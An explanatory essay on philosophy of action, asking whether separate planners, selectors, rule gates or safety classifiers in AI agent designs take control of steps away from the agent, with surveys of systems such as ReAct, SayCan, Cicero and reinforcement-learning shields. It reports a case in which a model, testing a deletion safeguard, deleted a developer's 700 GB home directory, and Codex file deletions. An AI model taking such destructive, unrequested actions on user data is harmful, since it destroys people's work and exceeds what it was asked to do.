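# Does a separate planner or selector take away an AI agent's control over its actions?

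## The question and the argument behind it

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task in many steps, typically by prompting a language model for the next command and then running it. Engineers often split this work between a component that plans and another that carries out the plan, and some systems add a component that chooses among proposed steps or blocks them. This division raises a question in the philosophy of action. If a separate component determines the next step, is that step still something the agent does, or only something that happens through it? The answer bears on who is responsible for the damage when a step goes wrong and, for those who think the capacity to act counts towards moral status, on the moral status of AI systems.

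### Acting and being moved

An action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that merely happens to it or in it. The philosopher Hong Yu Wong illustrates this distinction in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) with two pairs of movements. A person can raise her hand to greet someone, or her hand can go up because a magnetic pulse has stimulated her brain. The two movements may look the same, but she acts only when she greets someone. Wong's other pair is a deliberate kick and the knee reflex. The distinction also applies to thinking. Someone may reason her way to a solution, or it may come to her unbidden while her mind wanders.

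Ordinary grammar doesn't reliably pick out actions, since people also "do" things like cough, blush and thrash about in a seizure. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a woman who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. Moving her right arm is an action, but the left arm's movement is only an effect of that action, even though her intention governs it from start to finish.

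The most widespread account of what makes an event an action is the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson pioneered in 1963. On this theory, an action is an event that the agent's own reasons or intention cause in the right way. *Action*, in the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the role of causes with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Suppose Larry wants a haircut but also wants a bottle of cream soda, and believes that Gus has some. Either desire would make sense of the trip, so if he went for the haircut and not for the soda, something must make that true. Davidson's answer was that the desire for a haircut caused him to go. In later versions of the theory, desire and belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement. The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude deviant causal chains, in which an intention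 causes the intended movement so oddly that the movement seems not to be an action.

An action can have results the agent did not want. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a burglar she didn't know was there. Davidson counted flipping the switch, lighting the room and alerting the burglar as one event under several descriptions, so she did alert the burglar, though not intentionally. Software that destroys the wrong files may likewise have acted, if software can act at all.

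Wong separates two problems. The problem of agenthood is whether a system is an agent. The problem of action is whether a given stretch of its behaviour is an exercise of its agency or merely something that happens to it. Agenthood has to be settled first, because a system that cannot act has no actions to identify. Almost nobody doubts that healthy adult humans are agents, so philosophers writing about them could skip this step, but they cannot skip it when writing about software.

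Wong leaves open whether AI systems are agents and asks for evidence of both how a system behaves and how it works internally. Wong was cautious partly because models that have long since been replaced scored poorly on tests of abstract reasoning. *Position* (2025) argues that language model agents have built-in "pathologies of agency" and are not agents in the normal sense. The causal theory could allow AI systems to count as agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the theory holds that a being can act intentionally if it has the right functional organisation, meaning that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right events in the right way. This doesn't require a brain, but it does require real desires and beliefs, which many would deny that software has.

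The question about planners is a case of the problem of action. It matters only if we assume, at least for the sake of argument, that software can be an agent. If software never acts, then no step it takes is its own action, however its parts are arranged, and adding a planner can't take away its control over its actions.

### What an AI agent is made of

A language model is a trained network that turns text into text. On its own it does very little. The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a thing with no memory between calls and no loop, which answers one prompt and stops. It can write out a request to use a tool, but other software has to run the tool. That other software is the scaffold: it supplies memory, tools, loops and rules. (Some engineers reserve "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for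 the instructions and tool descriptions. Usage has not settled, and "scaffold" can cover both.)

A language agent is a language model and a scaffold that act together over many steps. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes one design in which the scaffold keeps files of the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in plain English. The agent has the model summarise what it observes and adds the summary to its beliefs. It then has the model form a plan from its beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* compares the model to the agent's cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but is only part of the animal.

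In such a system, a planner decides in advance which steps to take. A selector picks, ranks or blocks steps that another component has proposed. An executor carries out the chosen steps. A language model, a few lines of ordinary code or a person can do any of these jobs, and one component can do more than one.

*BEAGLE* (2026), a system for imitating learners who write code, shows how tightly a planner can constrain an executor. Its "Strategist" produces a goal, a mindset and a directive, which the software inserts into the prompt of an "Executor" as a hard constraint. The Executor follows a flawed directive even though it can see the code and the error messages, and so often has the information to find a better fix. The designers intended this, because a simulated learner that silently corrected every mistake would not behave like a real one.

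### One deletion, five wirings

Suppose a user tells a software agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes a folder the user needed. The following versions of this case differ only in how the system arrives at the delete command.

- **A.** One language model works in a loop. It inspects the disk, classes the folder as clutter and issues the delete command.
- **B.** A planner writes out the steps, one of which is to delete the folder. Another model executes them.
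- **C.** A model proposes four steps: compress the logs, empty the cache, ask the user, delete the folder. A scorer, which gives each proposal a number, picks the deletion.
- **D.** A model proposes to move the folder to a second disk. A rule-based gate forbids writing to that disk and puts a deletion in its place. (A milder gate would only block the move, and the model would then come up with the deletion itself.)
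- **E.** A person at a console picks every step, this one included.

In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot, in *Bad news*, described asking Claude Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for a way to stop agents from filling the disk with temporary files. Guillemot found Fable's script over-complicated, and Fable then started an unrequested adversarial review of its own design. The review triggered a safety classifier twice, and each time the software handed the work to a different model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote a delete script that was supposed to be unable to touch anything outside the temporary folder. It tested the script by trying to delete Guillemot's home directory, and the script deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported a loss of 700 gigabytes, including a week's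 work.

There are three or four candidates for who deleted the files. Guillemot blames Fable in the first line and Claude in the next, but according to the detailed account, Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the script. Tom's Hardware also blames Claude, but adds that the automatic switch of models may have contributed. The case doesn't exactly match any of the five wirings, because the classifier chose which model would do the work but didn't choose any of the steps.

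A statement about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted in July, shifts in the same way between the model and the scaffold around it. Thibault Sottiaux, explaining a handful of reports of deleted files, wrote that the model "makes an honest mistake". But he also wrote that the deletions mostly occurred when users had given the tool full access and were running it without a sandbox or automatic review. Those conditions are part of the scaffold and its settings, which the model did not control.

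### The removal argument

In wirings B to E, the agent seems to have lost something that it had in wiring A. The following argument, referred to here as the removal argument, is an attempt to identify what. It is a reconstruction from ideas in the philosophy of action, not the position of any single author.

1. An event is an agent's action only if the agent guides it.
2. The planner or selector guides the steps.
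3. The planner or selector is not the agent, nor part of it.
4. What something else guides, the agent does not guide.

So the steps are not the agent's actions.

To guide a process is to steer it as it unfolds, ready to correct it if it goes off course. The idea comes from Harry Frankfurt, who made action depend on whether movements occur "under the person's guidance" (quoted in Di Nucci, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, 2013). Control is the broader capacity to make behaviour match one's aims reliably across a range of circumstances. An agent that guided none of its own steps would have little control, so an argument about guidance also bears on control.

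The argument is valid if "something else" in premise 4 means something that is neither the agent nor part of it. A person's motor system steers her arm when she reaches for a cup, and if that system counted as something else, the argument would imply that she has never reached for anything. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3.

The other premises are also open to doubt. A planner that writes a list and then shuts down does not guide the actions as they happen, so premise 2 looks weaker for some versions of wiring B than for wiring E, where the person is present at every step. Premise 4 assumes that an action can have only one guide. But a learner driver and an instructor with a second brake pedal are both ready to correct the same car's course, and it would be odd to conclude that the learner is not driving.

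A causal theorist might object to premise 1 on the ground that causes, not guidance, make an event an action, but they face much the same worry if the planner is outside the agent. On versions of the causal theory that give intentions a central place, an intention differs from a mere desire because it settles what to do. In wiring B, the plan settles what to do, so the deletion would result from a plan that is not the agent's own.

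Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the steps are not the agent's actions, and leaves open whose they are. In wiring E, the obvious candidate is the person at the console. In wiring D, the corresponding candidate would be a list of rules, which is not someone who can act, so the deletion might be no one's action.

### What "the agent" refers to

Premise 3 doesn't specify what "the agent" is. It could mean at least three things: the language model, the executor or the whole system. Engineers mostly mean the whole system. Hugging Face repeats the community's formula "Agent = Model + Harness", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Sottiaux's "honest mistake", however, belongs to the model alone. The executor in wiring B could also easily fit Hugging Face's definition of a sub-agent,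 which is something with its own model and scaffold that reasons independently on a task another agent has given it.

The truth of premise 3 changes with the candidate:

| Wiring | The agent is the language model | The agent is the executor | The agent is the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one model decides | No separate planner or selector | No separate planner or selector | No separate planner or selector |
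| B: planner and executor | True only if a different network plans | True | False |
| C: scorer picks | True if the scorer is not the same network | True | False |
| D: rule-based gate | True | True | False |
| E: person picks | True | True | True |

The same deletion can therefore be the whole system's action without being the executor's. The condition in the first column is there because a developer can call one trained network twice, first to plan and then to execute, which creates an ambiguity that does not arise with human planners. If "the model" means the network, it has followed its own plan, but if it means the network only in its executing role, the plan came from outside.

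Wiring E is the hardest case for anyone who tries to avoid the argument's conclusion by defining "agent" broadly, because the person at the console is not part of the software in any ordinary sense.

The last column is also less reliable than it looks, because it counts every component in the package as part of the agent, and engineers decide what goes in a package for their own convenience. The vendor might ship the gate in wiring D inside the product, or the customer's IT department might run the same rules on its own server. If the packaging decided the matter, moving the gate from one machine to the other would change whether it was the agent that deleted the folder, even though every command and rule stayed the same.

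## How planners and selectors are built into AI agents

The five wirings of the deletion case are simplified versions of designs that engineers have built. According to the removal argument's second premise, the planner or selector guides the steps. Whether this is true of the real designs depends on what each component receives, what it sends on and whether another component can overrule it.

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, describe agents in terms that fit most of these designs. In each cycle, an agent proposes one or more candidate actions, evaluates them by giving each a value, selects one and executes it. If no candidate is good enough, the agent proposes more. Ordinary program code fixes the order of the stages, but a language model can do much of the processing within them.

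Most of the designs below date from before 2025. Their models are long obsolete, and some of the reasons for the designs no longer apply, but current agents still contain many of the same parts.

### One model in a loop

In wiring A, one model makes all the choices. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version, in which a language model alternates between thoughts and actions. Thoughts are text the model writes for its own later use, and actions are commands, such as a Wikipedia search. The software around the model runs each command, adds the result to the prompt as an observation and calls the model again, until the model issues a command to finish.

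At step t, the model has a context c_t, which contains all earlier actions and observations, and a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each possible next action. ReAct adds every possible piece of text to the set of actions, so a thought counts as an action whose only effect is to lengthen the context. Any plan is therefore text in the context, and the model can revise it at any step, because the result of each command enters the context before the model writes the next one. A person can revise the plan too. Yao and colleagues showed that editing a thought in the middle of a run could correct what the agent did next.

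ReAct has no separate planner or selector, but the software still determines which tools the model can use and when it stops. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this division between model and software as a split in the agent's control. In the 2022 experiments, the model often failed by repeating the same thought and action. In one variant, if the model had not answered within a set number of steps, the software switched to a different method. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still uses the ReAct loop.

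### Planning before acting

In 2023 LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, released an early version of wiring B, described in its *Plan-and-Execute Agents*. A language model receives the user's request and writes a plan, and a small program splits the plan into a list of steps. An executor, itself a ReAct-style agent, then receives one step at a time and works out which tools to use for it.

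In this first version, the planner ran once, at the start. The executor had some freedom in how it carried out a step but could not get the step changed. If the plan said to delete a folder and the executor found last week's work in it, the planner would not receive that information. LangChain expected to add a way to revisit plans. BabyAGI, another system of the time, already revisited its plan on every iteration.

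The planner doesn't have to be a language model. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used a classical planning program, which searches systematically for a sequence of moves from a starting state to a goal. They used it because language models planned badly. When they asked GPT-4 to rearrange five blocks, its fourth move broke the rules by putting a block on top of one that already had another block on it.

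In LLM+P, a human expert first writes a file that lists the possible actions and what each requires and changes. The language model receives the user's problem in English, along with one solved example, and writes a second file describing the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planning program uses both files to search for a plan. The model then translates the plan back into English, or the system passes it to a robot.

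When given a solved example, LLM+P found the shortest possible plan for the block puzzles 90% of the time. GPT-4 planning alone with the same kind of example found the shortest plan 15% of the time and a correct plan of any length 30% of the time. Without the solved example, LLM+P failed on every task in all seven test domains. In one of those attempts, GPT-4 invented a term that the planner's language didn't contain and left out the fact that one block was on the table.

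The planning program chooses every step, but the model writes the file that defines the problem. The program guarantees that its plan fits this file, so if the file misdescribes the world or the user's goal, the plan will correctly solve the wrong problem. It would be misleading to say that either component alone determined what the robot did.

Language models no longer need an outside planner for such puzzles. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks by using a new prompting method instead of a planner.

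### Picking among a model's proposals

The simplest form of wiring C is best-of-n sampling. A program asks one model for n separate answers, a scorer rates each one, and the program keeps the highest-scoring answer. The scorer is often another trained network. It can't write answers, so it can only choose among those the model produces, although with a large n it can favour answers that the model would rarely give. The model normally receives no information about which answer the program kept.

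A selector can simply pick the most common answer, without judging whether any answer is good. As a comparison for ReAct, Yao and colleagues had a model reason its way to an answer 21 times and took the most common one. This raised accuracy on one set of questions from 29.4% to 33.4%.

Tree search applies selection to unfinished plans. Liu and colleagues tested a version called Tree of Thoughts, in which the model extends a partial plan with several allowed moves, and the same model then rates how likely each resulting path is to reach the goal. A few lines of code use the ratings to decide which paths to extend. Unlike in best-of-n, the selection affects what the model writes next, because the model continues only from the selected paths. With GPT-4 and a limit of 200 seconds, the method solved 5% of the block puzzles, fewer than GPT-4 solved when asked directly.

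A robot called SayCan gives a selector a larger part. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected a language model to a kitchen robot with a fixed repertoire of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". The model doesn't invent steps. It receives the user's instruction and gives each skill a probability of being the right next step. A separate network, trained by trial and error, looks at the robot's current surroundings and estimates the chance that each skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. The system multiplies the two:

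score = (model's preference for the skill) × (estimated chance of success)

The score is a product because a skill helps only if it is the right one and it works. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score.

Suppose a user has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. In this example, with invented numbers, the model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The chance of picking up a sponge that isn't there is 0.1, while the chance of finding one is 0.9. Multiplying these gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge instead of taking the model's first choice. With these chances of success, the robot would try to pick up the sponge only if the model scored that skill more than nine times as high as finding one. Either component can rule out a skill by giving it a value of zero.

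The system then adds "find a sponge" to the prompt as the robot's chosen step and has the model rate the options for the next one. The model therefore continues from a text that reads as if finding a sponge had been the robot's choice all along, because the prompt doesn't show that the model had rated a different step higher. The prompt also doesn't record whether the skill worked. If the robot fails to find a sponge, the system may have no way to detect this except through the new estimates of success at the next step.

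In a mock kitchen, human raters judged that SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions. The figure fell to 67% when Ahn and colleagues removed the selector's estimates of success and always took the skill the model rated highest. Most of the difference came from particular kinds of task, such as instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, where the score fell from 64% to 18%. The score stayed at 93% on instructions that spelled out what to do, apparently because the model's highest-rated skills were good enough without correction.

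### A planner that controls what a model says

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at the same time. In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a program that played it at the level of strong human players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). In 40 online games, its average score was more than double that of its human opponents.

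Cicero chose its moves with a strategic planner rather than its language model. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, then chose a move for Cicero. Before Cicero wrote to another player, the planner also picked a move for that player that was plausible and would be good for Cicero. The language model received this pair of moves, which the researchers called an intent, and wrote messages to match. If the intent was for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might ask for that support.

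Meta's researchers took messages from thousands of human games and labelled each message with the moves it seemed to point to. They then trained Cicero's language model to produce the message from the label. During play, the planner supplied the moves in place of the labels. Meta says that Cicero "uses this plan to control a language model".

The plan did not fully control the model's messages. Experts judged 93% of them consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that saw the board but received no intents. Filters then discarded messages that contradicted the intent, made no sense or gave away too much to an enemy. In a small test, the filter for contradictions caught about 65% of the faulty messages.

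Information also flowed the other way. The planner worked out its intents afresh every time Cicero sent or received a message. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero planned to pull back its fleet and move its armies away from the coast. When England replied with hostility, it planned an attack on Edinburgh instead. When England asked for too much, Cicero planned to pull back the fleet but keep its armies where they were. The planner also gave a small bonus to moves that fitted the conversation. It chose the move a with the highest value of

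u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u(a) is how good the move is expected to be for Cicero, τ(a) is how likely a human player would be to make it after that conversation, and λ was set at only 0.003. What Cicero had said could therefore tip a close decision, but the language model had no way to block a move.

Premise 2 is much more plausible for Cicero's planner than for LangChain's. Cicero's planner followed the negotiation and changed its plan when the other players' replies warranted it, which comes close to guidance in Frankfurt's sense. If "the agent" means the language model, it chose none of Cicero's moves, and even its messages served a plan it had not made.

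### Gates that block or replace actions

Wiring D resembles an older technique from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Trial and error can be dangerous, so Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017) put a "shield" between the learner and the world. Engineers write down safety rules and a rough description of how the environment can behave. Before the learner starts, an algorithm uses these to work out which situations could lead to an unavoidable violation. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to one of those situations and leaves the learner free to choose among the rest.

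One example is a water tank that can hold 100 litres and must never overflow. Up to two litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. So even a gate that only enforces rules can block an action because of what could happen several steps later.

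A shield can sit before or after the learner. If it sits before, it sends the learner a list of safe actions, and the learner picks one. If it sits after, the learner picks freely and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The learner can also send a ranked list, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action. If every action on the list is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe action from outside the list. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this substitute as "arbitrary but fixed", meaning that any safe action will do as long as the shield always uses the same one in the same situation. The agent then takes an action that no component preferred. If the gate in wiring D worked like this, it would have deleted the folder only because its designers' algorithm happened to settle on deletion from among the permitted actions.

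The learner cannot overrule the shield in either position. The designers decide what it learns from an unsafe choice. They can penalize the choice, so that the learner comes to avoid it, or credit it with whatever reward the substitute earned. With the second option, the learner may go on choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, because they always turn out fine. A learner that has finished training "does not even need to know that it is shielded", but the shield then has to stay in place permanently. Research on shields continues, including *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

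### Planning inside and outside the model in 2026

Today's models plan much better than those of 2022 and 2023, and developers have kept outside orchestration mainly for long jobs. In an orchestrated system, one model typically receives the whole task, divides it up and writes a prompt for each of several other models. These do their parts and report back to the orchestrator, which can use a result, discard it or assign more work. LangChain's original planner did not see the results of its instructions. The workers usually see only their own part of the task, and can raise objections only in their reports.

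In March 2026 Anthropic described a system for building software over several hours with three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. In an earlier version, one agent split a product description into a list of tasks, and a coding agent worked through them one feature at a time. In the newer system, the planner turns a short request into a detailed specification, according to OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*. The generator writes the program in stages, and the evaluator tests the running program and reports where it falls short of set criteria. Anthropic separated the evaluator from the generator because agents consistently overrated their own work.

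A specification leaves far more decisions to the generator than a list of commands would. For example, the planner might require that users can delete old projects, but the generator still decides which files to change and how. The evaluator sends its verdicts to the generator, which then revises its own code. The evaluator is therefore more like an editor than a shield, which replaces the learner's action with its own.

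The amount of planning the software should do depends on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and that these can go out of date. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so engineers made the software clear the model's context along the way. This remedy needed rethinking for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with software that gave them extra tools, but Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, finished it using only screenshots.

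Other functions stay outside the model however well it plans. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes Anthropic's hosted service for agents, in which the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails. The software that calls the model runs separately from the protected environment where the model's code executes, and a log records every call and result. So a current agent may well make its own plan, but people and other programs still limit what it can do and can check afterwards what it did.

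### When the software picks the model

One of the safeguards on Fable 5 picks which model will respond, whereas the selectors in the designs so far pick a step, a plan or an answer. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead of Fable 5. Anthropic said at the launch that the user is told whenever this happens, and that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also has a setting that makes it refuse flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8.

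The classifiers deliberately flag many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" that lets through only requests that look clearly safe, because a stricter filter is less likely to miss a dangerous request. Developers complained, and in September Anthropic loosened the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would trigger them 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity.

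Fable 5 can't override a classifier, but the classifier doesn't control what Opus 4.8 does after the handover. In Guillemot's case, the handover therefore helps explain why Opus 4.8 was doing the work, but not why it tested its script on a home directory.

The classifiers also make it harder to say what "the agent" is. Anthropic sells the same model, with some of the safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5, so the name "Fable 5" seems to refer to the trained network together with the systems that can take a task away from it.

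### The designs side by side

In the table below, feedback means either the results of a step or another component's verdict on it.

| Design | Who originates the steps | Who picks | Who can veto | Who gets feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (2022) | The model | The model | No separate component, but the software can end the run | The model, after every action |
| Plan-and-execute, first version (2023) | The planner; the executor works out the details | The planner | Nobody | The executor only |
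| LLM+P (2023) | The planning program, working from the model's description of the problem | The planning program | Nobody | Nobody while the plan is being made |
| Best-of-n | The model | The scorer | The scorer, by giving a low score | Normally nobody |
| Tree search (2023) | The model | A search program, using the model's ratings | The search program, by dropping a path | The model, which continues from the surviving paths |
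| SayCan (2022) | Engineers, who supply a fixed list of skills | The product of the model's preference and the chance of success | Either component, with a value of zero | The success estimator sees the surroundings; the model sees only which skills were picked |
| Cicero's moves (2022) | The planner | The planner | Nobody | The planner, after every message |
| Cicero's messages (2022) | The language model, working from the planner's intent | The language model and the filters | The filters | The language model, through the conversation |
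| Shield before the learner (2017) | The learner, within the shield's list | The learner | The shield | The learner |
| Shield after the learner (2017) | The learner, or the shield if it replaces the action | The learner, unless its choice is unsafe | The shield | The learner, in a form its designers choose |
| Orchestrator and workers | The orchestrator sets the tasks; the workers choose the steps | The workers, within their tasks | The orchestrator, by discarding results | The orchestrator and the workers |
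| Planner, generator and evaluator (2026) | The planner writes the specification; the generator writes the code | The generator | The evaluator can find fault, but the generator makes the changes | The generator |
| Fable 5 safeguard (2026) | Whichever model is responding | The classifiers pick the model; the model picks the steps | The classifiers | The user, who is told of the switch |

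## Guidance by the agent and guidance by a mechanism

Some of these components, such as Cicero's planner and the shields, correct a run in progress. Whether such corrections take anything away from the agent depends on what guidance is and when it belongs to the agent. Premise 1 of the removal argument, that action requires guidance, rests on Frankfurt's essay *The problem of action* (1988), first published in 1978.

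### What a causal history leaves out

Frankfurt argued against the causal theory. He accepted that actions have causes, but denied that an action must, by its nature, have a particular kind of causal history. In one of his examples of a deviant causal chain, a man at a party intends to spill his drink to signal his accomplices to start a robbery. The thought makes him so anxious that his hand trembles and the drink spills. His desire and belief have caused the movement he intended, but he hasn't acted.

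Frankfurt thought causal theories would always face such cases, because the states they mention may be over before the movement begins. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, traces several of Frankfurt's objections to this gap. One is that a list of earlier causes leaves out how a person is "in touch with" her movements while she acts.

*Objections to Davidson's early causal theory* (Speaks, 2009) suggests that a causal theorist could close the gap by requiring the desire and belief to keep causing the movement until it ends. Frankfurt answered with the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver never intervenes because she is happy with its speed and direction. Frankfurt argued that the car still moves under her guidance because she was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and in a position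 to do so more or less effectively. Alfred Mele, who defends causal theories, replied that her intention sustains the drive even while she does nothing.

Di Nucci sides with Frankfurt. He argues that cases like the spilled drink trouble the causal theory because the person in them has no control over what happens. He infers that people's intuitions about action already include a control condition, and that if control is necessary for action, the right causal history can't be sufficient. He concedes that this argument is incomplete, because a causal theorist might explain control itself in causal terms, for instance by requiring that the agent's intention guide the movement. In his view, the attempts so far have failed. He rejects the idea that an event is an action because mental states with the right content caused it, though he doesn't deny that mechanisms underlie guidance or that intentions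 play a part in it.

Di Nucci also calls guidance a passive form of control. If controlling a movement were itself an action, defining action in terms of control would be circular. The coasting driver, for example, has control without exercising it.

This approach suits software because an engineer can disturb a run and see whether anything corrects it, without first settling whether the software has desires. But as Aguilar notes, some actions are ballistic, meaning that they happen too fast for anyone to correct once they have begun. A delete command is usually like this, whether a person or a program issues it. An agent can still guide the sequence of steps, with a chance to stop before each one. Premise 1 therefore has to concern the sequence, because if it applied to each command, it would imply that people don't delete files either.

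### Spiders, pupils and compensating mechanisms

Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when something is ready to adjust it to compensate for interference, and the cause of the interference does not also explain the adjustments. If a download fails because the network dropped and a program tries again, the download is purposive, because the network fault explains the failure but separate code explains the retry. The motion of a stone rolling around an obstacle is not purposive, because the obstacle and the slope explain both the interruption and the new path.

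Much purposive behaviour isn't action. A person's pupils adjust as the light changes, but she doesn't adjust them. Frankfurt attributed this adjustment to a local process in her body, so he needed to distinguish guidance by the agent from guidance by something in the agent. Without that distinction, digestion and every automatic correction the body makes would count as things people do.

The distinction applies to other animals too. A spider walking along the ground moves its own legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and works them in the same pattern, the spider is being moved. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, a set of lecture notes on Frankfurt, lays out the argument that he drew from spiders:

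1. There is a contrast between acting and being moved in the lives of spiders.
2. The contrast in human lives is the same.
3. Spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate.
4. So intention can't explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So it can't explain the contrast in humans.

The second premise is the easiest to attack. Human and spider movements might both count as "doing" for different reasons, just as bats and beetles both fly but with different kinds of wings. The third premise is less secure than it looks, and the lecturer, who once treated it as obvious, has since marked that as a mistake. But even if the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, it gives some reason not to require every agent to reflect or deliberate. Frankfurt reserved "intentional action" for what an agent undertakes more or less deliberately and self-consciously. In his terms, a spider's walk is an "intentional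 movement", which requires only that the spider guide it.

The main objection to Frankfurt is that he doesn't say what makes a mechanism's guidance the agent's. He listed that question as one of the two problems a theory of action has to solve. He remarks that we don't normally guide the compensating mechanism, and that when we act, its activity simply is "our guidance of our behaviour". This avoids a regress in which each mechanism would need another to guide it. But he identifies the right mechanism as the one at work when we are acting, and acting is what the theory was supposed to explain.

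A sophisticated mechanism behind an action doesn't show that the agent is guiding it. Aguilar mentions anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand carries out complex actions that the patient disowns. Showing that something shapes the behaviour isn't enough either. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* points out that a road guides a driver, and the structure of a web guides the spider walking on it.

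LangChain's first planner ran only once, and it guided its executor much as a road guides a driver. Premise 2 is true of that planner only if "guide" has this sense. But premise 4 is then false, because a driver who follows a road still guides the car.

### Finding the agent among its parts

The causal theory has its own version of this difficulty, known as the disappearing-agent or absent-agent problem. The desires, beliefs and intentions in its causal chain are all inside a person, but the person herself doesn't seem to do anything. *Agency and Alienation* quotes the philosopher David Velleman's 1992 description of the task as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". Frankfurt's theory also needs a solution, because a compensating mechanism, like an intention, is not the person.

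Velleman's example is a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's remarks provoke him, he answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had produced a resolution to end the friendship before they met, which made his replies sharper. His motives caused the resolution and the resolution caused his behaviour, but he may feel that his resentment was speaking, not him.

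Velleman asked what an agent contributes beyond having motives. He answered that an agent weighs the motives against each other and adds force to the one that gives the better reason for acting. He proposed that the mental state behind this is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person can step back from any other desire and ask whether to act on it, but she can't step back from this one in the same way, because asking the question already involves looking for reasons. Velleman counts the force that this desire adds to another motive as the agent's own contribution.

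In wiring A, the nearest equivalent would be a stable tendency in the model to weigh considerations and act on the better supported one. The text that a ReAct-style model writes between commands sometimes looks like weighing, but it may not drive the next command. In wiring B, the planner does the weighing and the executor receives the result. If the executor is the agent, nothing in it played the agent's role in deciding to delete the folder. In the version of wiring D that substitutes a deletion, the model weighed the options and chose to move the folder, and the gate then replaced the move with a deletion without weighing anything.

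Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, objects that accounts of this kind leave out most animals. A lioness acts when she stalks her prey, but she doesn't reflect on her motives. Velleman can fairly reply that he was explaining a fuller kind of action than the lioness's, but this leaves Frankfurt's question about spiders unanswered. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, rejects the search for a state inside the mind that could stand in for the agent. She thinks we should look instead for the agent's place in the world.

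In *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, Baril (2020) proposes a less demanding condition that replaces actual reflection with a disposition to endorse one's behaviour. This fits ordinary life better, because people don't usually review their motives before acting. But it makes ownership too easy for some executors, since a model that readily approves whatever its instructions contain would own every step that any planner gave it.

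### Central control and whole organisms

Buehler looks for the answer in experimental psychology. A macaque searching a bush for berries guides its attention from place to place. If a bright object suddenly appears, it captures the monkey's attention without the monkey guiding the shift. According to Buehler, guided shifts involve the central executive system, which allocates memory and processing capacity among a primate's other psychological systems. It has at least three functions: switching between tasks, keeping relevant information active, and inhibiting distractions and habitual responses.

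Some of the evidence comes from experiments that overload this system. When people had to do sums or generate random numbers during a visual search, distractors drew their attention more often. In another experiment, people memorised a colour and then searched a display for something else. The memorised colour distracted them, and the effect doubled when they couldn't predict whether the search or a test of their memory would come first. The researchers attributed this to people keeping both tasks active, which gave the colour some of the resources that normally go to the search target.

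These findings support a correlation between executive control and guidance in primates. Buehler only conjectures that, in other agents, guidance belongs to the individual when the process is controlled by central structures that integrate and coordinate the individual's subsystems. These structures need not be psychological. A commentator replied that the idea of a central executive may be no clearer than the idea of guidance it is supposed to explain. This worry is stronger for software, because no body of experiments has established which component, if any, is the executive.

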